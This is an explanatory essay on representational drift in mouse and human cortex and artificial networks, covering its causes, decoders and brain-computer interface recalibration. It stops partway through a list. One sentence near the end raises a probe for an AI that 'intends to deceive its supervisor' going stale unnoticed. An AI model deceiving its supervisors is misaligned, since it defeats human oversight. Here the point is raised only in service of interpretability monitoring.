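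Developers often train networks with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), so weight decay would pull the two-weight network back towards equal weights. With more hidden units, though, the weights can still change in some ways without affecting the output or the penalty. If the network has two hidden units, A and B, with weights cos *φ* and sin *φ* leading in and the same weights leading out, its output is (cos² *φ* + sin² *φ*)*x*, which equals *x* at every angle *φ*, and the penalty is always 2. At 0° only A responds to the input, and at 90° only B does. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov show that in their network, too, rotations of the hidden activity are the only freedom that weight decay leaves.

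### Synapses that change without a learning signal

Some synapses change even when the animal is learning nothing. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (Aitken, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) cites work on the visual cortex of adult macaques in which some contact points on nerve fibres appeared or disappeared within several days, although certain synaptic structures last much longer. If a neuron's inputs are replaced at random, its tuning will probably change too.

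Random changes can't be the whole explanation, because they would rarely preserve behaviour. If *w*₁ changes from 1 to 2 by chance and *w*₂ stays the same, the output doubles. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that turnover by itself would gradually return learned weights to their initial state, and the animal would forget.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* demonstrates the problem in a simulation. When the hidden weights drifted at random and the output weights were frozen, performance got much worse. When learning continued, the output weights adjusted to the hidden ones and the error stayed small. So if turnover drives drift, some form of learning must continually compensate for it.

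Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, combine the two processes in a model of how a synapse's strength *w* changes:

Δ*w* = *ρ*(*w*) · (*kH* + *ξ*)

Here *ξ* is random change that does not require neural activity. *H* is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together, and *k* scales its contribution. The factor *ρ*(*w*) makes strong synapses change more than weak ones. In this model most of the drift comes from *ξ*, and *H* limits this drift under normal conditions.

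Neural codes can also change without changes to existing synapses. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* models how newly born neurons could make the code for smells drift. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* shows that changes in excitability alone can make neurons drop in and out of a code and shift their tuning. If synaptic noise drives drift, a neuron should sometimes reverse its tuning completely, whereas in the excitability model each neuron's tuning stays near one value. An old label for a neuron would therefore be less misleading if excitability were the main cause.

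### Learning after performance levels off

Most artificial networks learn by gradient descent. After each example or small batch, the training program calculates the loss, a number that measures the error, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Even a well-trained network makes small errors on individual examples, so the weights keep changing if training continues.

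The loss is like a valley with a level floor, where every point on the floor is a set of weights that does the task equally well. Steps up the side raise the loss, and later steps bring the weights back down, so this movement is noise in the sense used earlier. Steps along the floor leave the loss unchanged, so nothing reverses them and they accumulate as drift, which takes the form of a random walk.

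Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analyzed drift mathematically in a network that learns to reproduce its input. The network sees one input at a time from an unchanging source, and the random choice of each input was enough by itself to make the hidden representation rotate slowly. Training moves the weights along the valley floor, where the loss is lowest, only when earlier examples have knocked them slightly off it. Representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly than others in this network, which agrees with the slower drift of familiar smells in the piriform cortex.

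Drift can also have a preferred direction. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak trained a network to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor, adding a little random noise to each weight update. The loss fell quickly and then stayed flat. Over a much longer period, more and more hidden units became inactive, while those still active became more informative about position.

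They explain the direction with a loss that depends on two weights, *L*(*x*, *y*) = (*xy*)², where *x* and *y* now stand for weights. The loss is zero anywhere on the *x*-axis, so the axis is a valley floor. Suppose noise pushes the weights from (10, 0) to (10, 0.1). Gradient descent then moves them in the direction

−(2*xy*², 2*x*²*y*) = −(0.2, 20)

The large second number moves the weights back to the valley floor. The first is a hundred times smaller, but it always reduces *x*, whichever side of the floor the noise pushed the weights to. The valley's sides are less steep at smaller *x*, so the weights gradually move to where noise does less damage. In the corridor network, small changes to a silent unit's weights do not affect it, so drift towards flatter places silenced units.

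Ratzon and colleagues conclude that noisy learning has three overlapping phases. In the short first phase, the network learns the task. In the second, performance is steady but the representation drifts in a preferred direction, and statistics such as the number of active units change with it. In the third, those statistics are steady too, but individual units keep changing their tuning indefinitely. An analyst could detect the second phase, but not the third, by counting active units.

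Of 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and kinds of noise, all but a negligible few showed fast learning followed by slow directed movement. Gradient descent without noise produced no change after the network had learned the task, but two widely used variants of it, Adam and RMSprop, produced the slow movement without added noise.

Recordings from CA1 fit this account fairly well. In four datasets from different laboratories, the number of active cells or the share of place cells fell with experience of an environment, while the average cell became more informative about position. In a fifth, both measures were steady, but the mice had already spent six to nine days getting used to the track. Ratzon and colleagues suspect that most studies of drift begin so late that they capture only the third phase. The silencing of units is a less general result than the drift itself,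 because Ratzon and colleagues tied it to networks with a single hidden layer and to particular kinds of noise.

Aitken and colleagues tested how much drift ordinary training noise causes in image classifiers. They trained convolutional networks, which are often used to model the visual cortex, on small colour pictures of things such as birds and cars. They continued training after accuracy levelled off. When the only randomness was in which pictures appeared in each batch, the representation hardly drifted.

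Aitken and colleagues then added five types of noise, one at a time, and compared the results with recordings from mouse visual cortex. The best match was node dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. In both the mice and the dropout networks, drift was greatest in the directions where responses already varied most, and activity tended to move away from those directions. Developers use dropout to stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely, and the researchers suggest that something like it might benefit the brain in the same way. However, the resemblance is only indirect evidence that drift has a similar cause in both.

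The near-absence of drift in these networks doesn't contradict Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, since the drift they describe could be real but very slow. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, calculates its speed for several simple networks. For one that learns by a Hebbian rule, the rate is approximately

*D* ≈ *η*³*λ*²(*m* − 1)(*n* − *m*) / 8

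where *η* is the learning rate (the size of each training step), *n* and *m* are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and *λ* is the variance of the part of the input that the network has learned to ignore. This formula holds when *λ* is small. Because of the cube, halving the learning rate makes drift eight times slower.

Surprisingly, inputs the network ignores contribute to drift. Once this network has learned its task, an input that is entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant to the task causes no change. An input that mixes the two briefly pushes the weights off the solution, and these pushes add up to drift. When Pashakhanloo trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, the drift rate first rose with the number of outputs, then fell to zero when there were as many outputs as inputs and the network had nothing left to ignore.

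Random synaptic noise, by contrast, would cause drift at the same rate in every direction, and that rate would keep rising with the number of outputs. Pashakhanloo proposes testing animals on smells mixed with distracting ones, because an experimenter can control the number of distractors. If learning noise is an important cause of drift, adding distractors should speed it up.

### New memories in shared neurons

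The third cause is the storage of other memories, which can change the codes even without noise. *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage*, by Devalle, Zou and colleagues, starts from an old theoretical result that storing a new memory partly erases older ones when synapses have realistic biological limits. In their model, storing a memory tends to strengthen a synapse if the neurons on both sides are active in that memory, and to weaken it if only one of them is. If the same synapse helps to represent a familiar track, the response to the track changes too, even though the animal has learned nothing new about the track.

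When fitted to long-term recordings from mouse hippocampus, the model reproduced the session-to-session decline in similarity. It also predicted that cells with high firing rates would be more likely to stay active, because they receive many excitatory inputs and can lose a few without falling silent. The recordings confirmed this prediction, which agrees with the Dombeck laboratory's finding that excitable cells drift less.

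These recordings alone aren't enough to distinguish memory storage from random turnover, even though the model with memory storage fits them well. Devalle and colleagues first fitted a version with no memories, in which a random fraction of each cell's inputs were rewired between sessions, and it matched the data too. They then showed that storing memories could produce the same amount of rewiring.

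The timing of drift may be better evidence. GoodSmith and colleagues, who reduced drift in CA1 by inhibiting cells in the dentate gyrus, also found that drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes rather than building up steadily during an episode. Steady random turnover wouldn't produce that pattern. Neuroscientists think the inhibited cells help the brain distinguish similar experiences, so some of the drift in CA1 may come from a process that keeps separate visits to the same place distinct.

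### Time against experience

Random turnover should continue while a mouse sits in its cage, but learning about a track should happen mostly on the track. So researchers can learn something about why the codes change by varying time and experience separately.

In *Active experience, not time, determines within-day representational drift in dorsal CA1*, Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of experience and elapsed time within a single day. Mice ran on two similar, familiar tracks for different lengths of time. The more time they spent running on a track, the more the place code for that track drifted, regardless of how long had passed between visits.

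In *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects of hippocampal representational drift*, Geva, Deitch and colleagues (2023) followed mice for weeks as the animals explored two familiar environments, one every two days and the other every four (Geva 2022, *Differential effects of time and experience on hippocampal representational drift*). Over any four days, the same time passed for both codes, but the mice gained twice as much experience of the first environment as of the second.

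As time passed, cells changed how strongly they fired in both environments, while more experience changed their spatial tuning, and only in the environment where the mice had gained that experience. For example, a cell that fires ten times a second halfway along a track might later fire only five times a second in the same spot (a change in rate), or it might fire as strongly as before but near the far end (a change in tuning). A change in tuning is more likely than a change in rate to mislead an old decoder, as with the parietal neurons that switched preference.

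Devalle and colleagues can explain this division. Memories of unrelated events build up with time and overwrite inputs that carry no spatial information, which changes firing rates. The inputs that carry information about the track are all active only when the mouse is on it, so they change mostly then. In their first simulations, however, tuning depended on both time and experience. Experience became the stronger influence only after they let the inputs from CA3 drift as well.

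Lee and Brandon (2023), in *Time and experience are independent determinants of representational drift in CA1*, suggest that "experience" may partly mean variation in behaviour, since an active animal inevitably varies what it does. Both research groups checked several aspects of behaviour and found that these didn't explain their results. Lee and Brandon still consider the findings compatible with variable behaviour contributing to drift.

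In the visual cortex, experience seems to affect where the code drifts. Bauer and colleagues first followed mice with normal vision for about a month and measured each neuron's preferred orientation, the angle of stripes to which it responded most strongly. This preference changed by a median of about 0.3° per day, slow enough to be consistent with the steady responses to gratings that Marks and Goard reported. Bauer's group then fitted the mice with goggles whose cylindrical lenses let them see contours of only one orientation.

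After four weeks, the neurons' preferences had shifted towards the orientation visible through the goggles. The shifts were about as large as before, but more of them went in the same direction. When the researchers randomly reassigned the directions of the shifts among neurons in their data, the overall shift towards that orientation disappeared. Reassigning the sizes made little difference. Three weeks after the goggles came off, the original spread of preferences had largely returned.

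Bauer and colleagues call all these changes drift, including those that happened while the mice wore goggles. The changes under goggles don't meet the stricter definition, because the animals' visual input had changed. They are still good evidence that learning from experience affects the same tuning that drifts under normal conditions.

Findings from the prefrontal cortex add to the disagreement about experience. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* compared recordings made there a week apart. Some mice did a task every day in between and others had the week off, but the codes changed equally little in both groups. The researchers concluded that time drives drift in this area. With so little change, however, their comparison could easily have missed an effect of experience.

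| Area | What varied | Effect on drift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA1, within a day | Time running on the track | More running, more drift | Khatib and colleagues |
| CA1, over weeks | Time and number of visits | Time changes rates; visits change tuning | Geva and colleagues |
| Piriform cortex | How often mice met a smell | Familiar smells drift more slowly | Schoonover and colleagues |
| Visual cortex | Orientations the mice could see | Direction changes, amount does not | Bauer and colleagues |
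| Prefrontal cortex | Daily practice or a week's break | No difference | *A persistent prefrontal reference frame* |

Using a representation doesn't always make it drift faster. Repetition sped up changes in tuning in CA1 but slowed drift in the piriform cortex. A model of drift has to allow for both results, and Devalle and colleagues' model does, because repeating a pattern can increase or reduce its drift depending on the details of the inputs.

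### Does learning other things speed up drift?

A continually learning system would spend most of its time on things unrelated to the code an analyst is trying to read, and this other experience may affect how fast the code drifts. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024), in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, found that mice's code for a familiar track drifted less when the mice spent an hour in a novel environment after each visit. They had expected more drift, which should occur if new memories overwrite old ones.

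Van der Veldt and colleagues contrast this with Pashakhanloo's networks, which they take as evidence that learning additional tasks speeds up drift. But those networks learned only one task. They also received irrelevant input mixed with the relevant input, and Pashakhanloo notes that the work did not cover irrelevant stimuli that appear in a separate context. The equivalent for the mice would be a distraction while they were on the track. Elyasaf and colleagues instead put the mice somewhere else after their time on the track, so both results could be right.

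The result from the mice is still a problem for the overwriting theory. Elyasaf and colleagues suggest that each memory occupies its own region of the space of possible activity patterns, and that neighbouring memories limit how far it can drift. *Hebbian learning accounts for the effects of experience and novel exposure* reconciles the result with overwriting by making two assumptions. The first is that the two environments activate mostly different inputs to CA1, so learning about one barely affects the other. The second is that the brain can only learn a fixed amount in a given period. Learning about the novel environment then uses up capacity that would otherwise have gone to less notable events, some of which would have disturbed the code for the track.

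The second assumption was chosen to reproduce the result, so it needs an independent test. The parietal experiment described earlier produced a third result. When its mice learned new cues, the code drifted from day to day at about the same rate as before. The mice learned these cues in the same maze and used them for the same kind of decision, so this case differs from both of the others.

### Which causes software would share

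A digital system doesn't need to have synaptic turnover. A weight stored in memory keeps its value until a program changes it, and software has no newborn neurons, changes in excitability or dropout unless a programmer adds them. But some developers might have a reason to add turnover, because networks trained for a long time can gradually lose their ability to learn. Van der Veldt and colleagues note that some remedies pull weights back towards their random starting values or reset them.

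A brain-like AGI, by definition, learns during use. It has to learn from whatever happens next, so its updates will contain the kind of sampling noise that made Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network drift. Much of its input will also be irrelevant to any particular task.

Developers could reduce this drift by lowering the learning rate. If the cubic formula held, halving the rate would cut drift per step to an eighth. The system would need about twice as many steps to learn the same amount, so drift per amount learned would fall to about a quarter. But the formula comes from small linear networks that have finished learning a fixed task. A system in a changing world may never reach that stage, and Ratzon and colleagues suggest that this may keep networks in natural environments in the directed phase of drift.

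Storing new memories in shared weights will probably cause drift in a computer too. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* found that the amount of drift depends on how a network protects its old knowledge. Elyasaf and colleagues found that new experience slowed drift in mice, but this may not happen in a computer. If new experience slows drift only because the brain can do a limited amount of learning in a day, a computer that can make as many updates as its hardware allows would lack that protection.

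## What stays constant, and how the brain reads a changing code

A mouse can keep choosing the correct turn for weeks while the set of neurons that represents the maze changes. This could be because the changes don't affect the downstream neurons that use the code, or because those neurons adjust their connections as the code changes.

### Changes that cancel out

Suppose a downstream neuron adds up the activity of two others. When the mouse reaches a certain spot, the two input neurons fire at rates of 3 and 1, and the sum is 4. A few weeks later they fire at 1 and 3 in the same spot, and the sum is still 4. An observer who recorded only the first input neuron would see its response fall by two thirds and might think the memory was fading.

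The change, (−2, +2), lies in the readout's null space, like the shift between the two cheese-detecting units. A change to (1, 1) would lie outside it because the sum would drop to 2. The downstream neuron could then relearn its readout by doubling the strength of both connections, which would bring the sum back to 4.

A linear readout multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are *w*, a change Δ*r* in activity leaves the output the same when *w* · Δ*r* = 0. For one readout of 100 neurons, this is a single condition, so activity can change in 99 dimensions without affecting the output. Even a random change would have little effect at first, because on average only 1% of its squared length would lie along *w*.

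But small errors accumulate, and a population usually has more than one readout. In their review *Representational drift*, Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022) point out that neurons probably code for many features at once, so drift would have to avoid many dimensions to be harmless. A population of 100 neurons with 100 readouts whose weights are independent would have no null space.

The results differ by brain region. In mouse primary visual cortex, Aitken and colleagues found that linear classifiers lost little or no accuracy across days, even though the activity patterns had changed. In the piriform cortex, the old smell classifier ended up near chance, so most of the drift can't have been in its null space.

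### One readout for two weeks

In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the 2017 recordings of mice in the virtual T-maze to test how well a fixed readout could perform in the parietal cortex. For each day, they fitted a linear decoder that estimated the mouse's position, speed and heading. The average position error was 47 centimetres in a maze 4.5 metres long, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing.

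Decoders fitted on one day got steadily worse on others, so Rule and colleagues also fitted a single set of weights to all of a mouse's sessions together (7 to 10 sessions over 7 to 15 days). This decoder was only slightly worse than the daily ones, and it did much better than the same kind of decoder did on simulated data in which the code drifted randomly at a matched rate.

So some weights worked for up to two weeks, but finding them took recordings from the whole period. On the first day, many sets of weights would have worked about equally well, and an analyst would have had no way to tell which would last. Choosing the best neurons wouldn't have helped much either, because no more than 1% of cells consistently ranked in the top 10% for decoding.

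Rule and colleagues also measured how much of the drift fell outside the null space. They compared the direction of drift between sessions with the directions in which activity varies as the mouse moves through the maze. On a scale where 0 is the average for random directions and 1 is perfect alignment, the overlap was 0.15. Random drift would exceed about 0.07 only 5% of the time. The drift therefore affected the code for position more than random changes would, although it overlapped more with ordinary trial-to-trial noise (0.36).

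A fixed decoder did relatively well despite this overlap, possibly because the drift used only some of the available dimensions. Simulated drift restricted to 14 to 26 dimensions, around a fifth of the total, reproduced the decoder's performance in three of the four mice. Even so, Rule and colleagues expect drift to make any fixed readout fail eventually, and their analyses suggest that the code changes entirely over months.

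### How much relearning is needed

To find the smallest adjustment that would keep a readout accurate, Rule and colleagues fitted a separate decoder for each day while penalising changes in the weights between days. They minimised

(1 − *λ*) · (squared decoding error) + *λ* · (squared change in weights between sessions)

At *λ* = 0, each day gets its own best decoder, and as *λ* approaches 1, the weights hardly change. Letting the weights change by about 12–25% per session was enough to perform as well as the daily decoders.

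This calculation also used all the data at once, which a neuron can't do. So Rule and colleagues simulated a readout that learns as it goes, using a standard rule:

Δ*w* = *η*(*x* − *x̂*)*z*

Here *z* is the activity of the input neurons, *x* is the mouse's true position, *x̂* is the readout's estimate and *η* is the learning rate. The rule strengthens the weights from active neurons when the estimate is too low and weakens them when it is too high. With weight changes of about 10% per day, this readout did roughly as well as the single decoder fitted to all days. To do as well on randomly drifting data, it needed changes of 93% per day.

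The samples contained only 100 to 200 neurons, and a cortical neuron typically has at least ten times as many inputs. When Rule and colleagues pooled 1,238 neurons from different mice into one artificial population, the required change fell below 4% per day. Synapses could plausibly change that fast. The harder requirement is *x*, because the rule works only if the readout receives a signal of the mouse's actual position.

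### Correction without a teacher

Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, simulated a readout neuron that has no such information. It received input from 100 neurons representing position on a circular track, and at first it fired at one particular position. Rule and O'Leary then gave the input neurons new random tuning one at a time, 200 times in all, which was enough to replace the whole code twice.

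With fixed weights, the readout neuron fired more and more weakly. Raising its sensitivity restored its firing for a while, but after a substantial share of the inputs had changed, the neuron started responding to a new, random position. Combining sensitivity control with Hebbian learning worked much better.

When one of the 100 inputs changes, the other 99 still make the neuron fire in the right place. The variation in its firing falls slightly below its stored target, which switches learning on. Learning then strengthens the inputs that are active at that position, including any newly tuned to it. By the time all the original inputs have changed, the neuron has learned to use the new ones. The neuron's own output guides the correction, so the neuron needs no outside feedback.

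*Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability* reports a similar result in another model. A Hebbian readout neuron in that model kept track of a memory by weakening its connections from neurons that left the group representing the memory and strengthening those from neurons that joined.

A readout that learns from its own output can also reinforce its own mistakes. In longer simulations by Rule and O'Leary, the readout neurons gradually lost their original tuning and favoured the few positions that produced the strongest variation in the inputs. Making the neurons compete kept their tuning varied, but they could still swap preferred positions.

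The readouts were more stable when they had an internal model of which readout neurons should be active together. The network could compare incoming activity with the model's predictions and correct the difference. This requires some connections in the brain to stay fixed. The brain also has to reactivate the model often enough, through practice or replay, to catch errors while they are small.

Even an internal model can't prevent every error. On a circular track, every readout neuron's preferred position could shift by 10 degrees in the same direction. Their signals would still be consistent with each other, but they would all indicate the wrong position for the mouse. A T-shaped maze avoids this problem because it doesn't look the same after a small shift.

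Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, asked how well any decoder could read a drifting code without feedback. They simulated neurons tuned to different directions and gave a decoder the true directions only on the first day. After that, the decoder relied on the tendency of similarly tuned neurons to fire together. Each day it chose the tuning that best explained that day's correlations in firing without departing too far from its previous estimate. It stayed accurate long after a fixed decoder had fallen to chance.

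The correlations show how far apart two neurons' preferred directions are, but not what those directions are. To find the directions themselves, the decoder relies on the previous day's estimate, so its errors can build up. Larger populations help, because ten times as many neurons give about a hundred times as many pairs to compare.

Sudden changes are also easier to follow than gradual ones, because a small change in tuning looks much like noise. Micou and O'Leary estimate that sudden jumps made up about 74% of tuning changes in the parietal recordings and 58% in the visual cortex recordings. The difference between the two areas was not statistically clear.

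When neural activity changes, either the code or the outside world may have changed. A decoder based only on neural activity can't always distinguish the two, and using more neurons wouldn't necessarily resolve the ambiguity.

These models show that self-correction is possible, but they don't establish that brains do it this way. According to the 2022 review by Driscoll and colleagues, the mechanisms that would coordinate the necessary changes are unknown.

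### Rotation and preserved geometry

A code can also change so that every old readout fails but its internal structure stays the same. Suppose two neurons respond to place A with (3, 1) and to place B with (1, 0), measured as differences from each neuron's average, so values can be negative. Rotating both patterns by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) for A and (0, 1) for B.

The first neuron used to be most active at A and is now least active there. A readout that adds the two neurons gives 2 for A instead of 4. But the distance between the patterns for A and B is √5 both before and after. This is true of any rotation *Q*:

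‖*Qa* − *Qb*‖ = ‖*a* − *b*‖

The same rotation has to apply to every pattern to preserve the distances between them. If only A's pattern had rotated, the distance would have grown to √13. When all the patterns rotate together, a readout can recover its old output by applying the same rotation to its weights, because (*Qw*) · (*Qr*) = *w* · *r*.

Researchers test for preserved geometry by measuring how similar the activity patterns for different places or pictures are within one session, then checking whether those similarities are the same in later sessions. They don't need to assume that any single neuron kept its tuning.

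In *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, Keinath, Mosser and Brandon looked for stable relations of this kind in CA1. Five mice explored six enclosures over 32 days, with one recording per day. Two enclosures were familiar and had different shapes, and the other four had intermediate shapes. The researchers plotted each session as a point in two dimensions, placing sessions with similar place maps close together.

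Drift moved the points in one direction, and the shape of the enclosure moved them in another. These directions were 85 to 100 degrees apart in every mouse. A simulation reproduced this layout when drift affected the codes for all the enclosures in the same way, but not when each code drifted separately.

A reader could therefore identify the type of enclosure from old recordings. Keinath and colleagues took six consecutive recordings, one from each enclosure, and matched each later session to the most similar of the six. Even after 19 days or more, the match usually showed which half of the range of shapes the enclosure belonged to. The best match got steadily weaker over time, but the method only requires it to be closer than the other five.

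The plot reduces the activity of a large population to two dimensions, so a right angle there doesn't show that drift has no effect on the code for context. The geometry did change somewhat, with the maps of the two familiar enclosures differing more by the end than at the start, possibly because the mice were still learning to tell them apart. Keinath and colleagues also note that the apparent drift could be CA1 representing something else that changes from day to day, such as time or recent experience.

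### Drift in several regions at once

If connected brain regions each drifted independently, every region would have to keep adjusting to all the others. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026), by Peters, Hope and colleagues, looked for signs that the regions drift together. Six mice walked around a figure-8 maze while a robot carried a microscope along with them. Over 14 sessions in 47 days, the researchers recorded more than 110,000 neurons in the retrosplenial, visual, somatosensory and motor cortex.

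The correlation between activity at the same maze position in different sessions fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for the first and last. All four regions changed at about the same rate. When one region changed more than its own trend predicted, the others tended to as well. These departures from trend had an average correlation of 0.66 between regions, or 0.49 after the researchers adjusted for behaviour and left out the first three sessions.

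However, one microscope filmed all four regions at once. A blurry recording or an unusually drowsy mouse could make every region look different that day. Peters and colleagues acknowledge their test can't rule out such shared effects. If the coordination is real, a large change in one region would be a good reason to recheck decoders in the others.

The study also found that the geometry of the activity was largely preserved between sessions. Peters and colleagues divided the maze into 36 positions and measured how similar the activity was at every pair of positions. These similarities correlated at 0.957, on average, between sessions. Rotating one session's patterns to best fit another's, with a mirror reflection allowed, raised the match between sessions from 0.334 to 0.979.

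The 0.979 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Peters and colleagues fitted and scored each rotation on the same 36 positions. With *n* neurons, a rotation has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 adjustable parameters, or 4,950 for 100 neurons, which is enough to fit many chance patterns. Even when the researchers shuffled the position labels, the best rotation gave a match of 0.497, higher than the real data reached without rotation. A better test would fit the rotation on some positions and score it on the rest.

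The stable table of similarities is better evidence, since it involves no fitted rotation. But the researchers smoothed the recordings over time, which makes neighbouring positions look alike in every session. Shuffling the positions destroys that likeness, so the shuffled data can't show how much of the stability comes from the smoothing. The reward also moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, which changed the task slightly.

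### Preserved geometry may be easy to get

Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, found preserved geometry in people as well. They analysed brain scans of eight people who looked at thousands of natural scenes over about a year. The response to any one picture drifted, but the dissimilarities between responses to different pictures did not detectably change.

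This is quite indirect evidence about neurons. Each measurement in a brain scan combines the activity of a very large number of them, and most of the drift was a shift in the average response. The participants also saw different pictures in each session, so Roth and Merriam had to fit a model to each session's data and use it to simulate responses to a common set of 100 pictures.

The title of Schaffer (2023), *Stable geometry is inevitable in drifting neural representations*, suggests that these relations could stay stable even if the brain does nothing to protect them. In Rule and O'Leary's simulation, for example, the connections into each simulated neuron changed at random, yet the similarities between positions stayed roughly the same on average. Each neuron received a random mixture of the same stable inputs, and a large set of such mixtures tends to preserve the distances between inputs,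 whichever mixtures it contains.

For someone trying to read the code, it makes little difference whether preserved geometry comes from a special mechanism or from statistics. But if stable inputs preserve the geometry, it should change when the inputs change. In the olfactory model in *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system*, the code in the olfactory bulb keeps its basic geometry, while in the piriform cortex, the next stage, the geometry changes along with the tuning of individual neurons.

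Learning can change the geometry too. *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds amid adaptation* describes recordings from the mouse olfactory bulb in which the code rotated while the relations between smells stayed broadly the same. Repeated exposure also pushed some patterns apart and drew others together, depending on how similar they were. The 2022 review proposes that maintaining old knowledge shifts and rotates a population's activity patterns, while learning something new changes their geometry. If that is right, activity patterns in a system that keeps learning will change in both ways.

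### What an outside analyst can rely on

A label such as "neuron 12 fires at the left reward site" becomes false when neuron 12 stops firing there. In the figure-8 maze, the activity patterns for the two reward sites were relatively close together, and that could remain true even if every neuron changed its tuning. An analyst who wants a lasting record should therefore save the similarities among the activity patterns for a set of known inputs, as well as the labels of individual units.

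Repeating those inputs later would help show what kind of change has happened. If single units have changed but the similarities haven't, the code has probably rotated, and the analyst may be able to realign the old decoder. If the similarities have changed as well, the system may have learned something the old interpretation doesn't cover.

But relations alone don't show what the system is representing at a given moment. Knowing that the left and right reward sites have similar patterns doesn't tell the analyst which one the mouse has reached. Because the two loops of a figure-8 maze are mirror images, an analyst who matched old and new patterns only by their geometry could swap left and right. To avoid this, the analyst needs to know the mouse's true position at a few moments or more.

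Another option is to read the code where it has to stay constant. Rule and O'Leary note that neurons connected directly to sense organs or muscles need a consistent relationship with the outside world. But activity close to the muscles may reveal a decision only when the animal is already acting on it. Similarly, the most consistent parietal neurons were of little use until the mouse was already turning.

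Downstream neurons also have advantages that an outside analyst may lack. They receive the activity all the time, so they can correct for small changes before these add up, whereas an analyst who records once a month has to account for a month of drift at once. They can also benefit from feedback when the animal makes a mistake, such as when a mouse misreads its own code, turns the wrong way and gets no reward.

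An analyst can get similar feedback about a mouse's position by using a camera, or about a sentence's language by choosing a sentence whose language is known. This feedback is much harder to get for a claim such as "this pattern means the system intends to deceive its supervisor". Nobody can independently observe the intention, so a decoder for it could become outdated without anyone noticing.

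## Recalibrating decoders of brain activity

Brain-computer interfaces record neurons in a paralysed person's brain and use a decoder to turn the activity into cursor movements or text. Engineers who build them have dealt with stale decoders for many years. A stale decoder is easy to notice because the cursor stops going where the user wants. Researchers have measured how quickly decoders go stale and tested several ways to repair them.

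### How a cursor decoder works and fails

Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, analysed 73 sessions spanning five years from a man known as T5, who had two grids of 96 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. To fit a decoder, researchers put a target on a screen and asked him to try to move his hand towards it, as if using a joystick. Because they had chosen the target, they knew which way he was trying to go. They could then fit a linear rule:

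*v̂* = *W*(*r* − *μ*)

Here *r* is the activity on each electrode, *μ* is its average, *W* is a table of weights and *v̂* is the cursor's estimated velocity, which consists of two numbers.

The rule can go wrong in two places. If an electrode's average activity rises from 20 spikes per second to 30, the extra 10 act as a constant push, and the cursor slides to one side. Updating *μ* fixes this and doesn't require knowing what the user intended. In one example from T5, it raised *R*² from −0.21 (worse than always guessing the average) to 0.23.

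Changes in tuning make *W* wrong, which is harder to fix. In another example, the old decoder scored −0.016 even with updated averages, while a newly fitted one scored 0.53.

Both problems appeared within one to two weeks. By then the median sideways push was about 0.79 times as strong as T5's own signal at full effort, enough to make control almost impossible. The median angle between the old and new decoders' weights was 71°, and the median *R*² had fallen from 0.39 to 0.21. The median angle was 41° even within a session, so not all of the 71° came from change between weeks.

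### Faulty recordings or a changing code

Much of this decay may have nothing to do with representational drift. According to *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, tiny movements of an electrode relative to the tissue can change which neurons it records, within days or even hours. *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (Karpowicz, Ali and colleagues, 2025) also lists broken electrodes, dying cells and the body's reaction to foreign material as causes of unstable recordings. If an electrode loses a neuron that prefers leftward movements and picks up one that prefers upward movements, the recording looks as though a single neuron has changed its tuning.

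Experiments that track individual neurons suggest that the motor code itself can be fairly steady. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* shows nine units in a monkey whose preferred directions did not change significantly over eight days of ordinary arm movements. *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension* reports that the activity of neurons in mice stayed very similar for more than a month after the animals had stopped improving. However, *Automated long-term recording and analysis of neural activity in behaving animals* cites some studies that found significant changes within a single day.

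A decoder fails whether the electrodes slip or the brain's own activity changes, so engineers can often ignore the difference. The difference matters more for predictions about AI. An analyst can read every unit of an artificial network exactly, so any change in the readings is a real change in the network. The speed at which brain decoders lose accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how fast a probe on a continually learning AI would, though the methods for repairing decoders are more relevant.

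### Realignment in two dimensions

Suppose the activity of two neurons, measured as differences from their averages, is (1, 0) when a person wants to move right and (−1, 0) when they want to move left. The decoder reads the first coordinate and answers "right" if it is positive. Some weeks later, the code has rotated by 60°. The pattern for "right" is now

(cos 60°, sin 60°) ≈ (0.5, 0.87)

and the pattern for "left" is (−0.5, −0.87). The first coordinate still has the correct sign but is only half as large. If each trial adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the decoder used to make mistakes on about 2% of trials and now makes them on about 16%.

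After a rotation of 90°, the patterns are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first coordinate is zero for both, so the decoder performs at chance. Beyond 90°, that coordinate changes sign and the decoder is wrong more often than right. Because a rotation preserves the distances between patterns, a new decoder fitted to the rotated patterns would work as well as the old one did at the start.

Realignment keeps the old decoder and changes its input:

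1. Save some activity from the old period, along with what the person was trying to do.
2. Record new activity while the person tries to do the same things, and subtract the average from each set.
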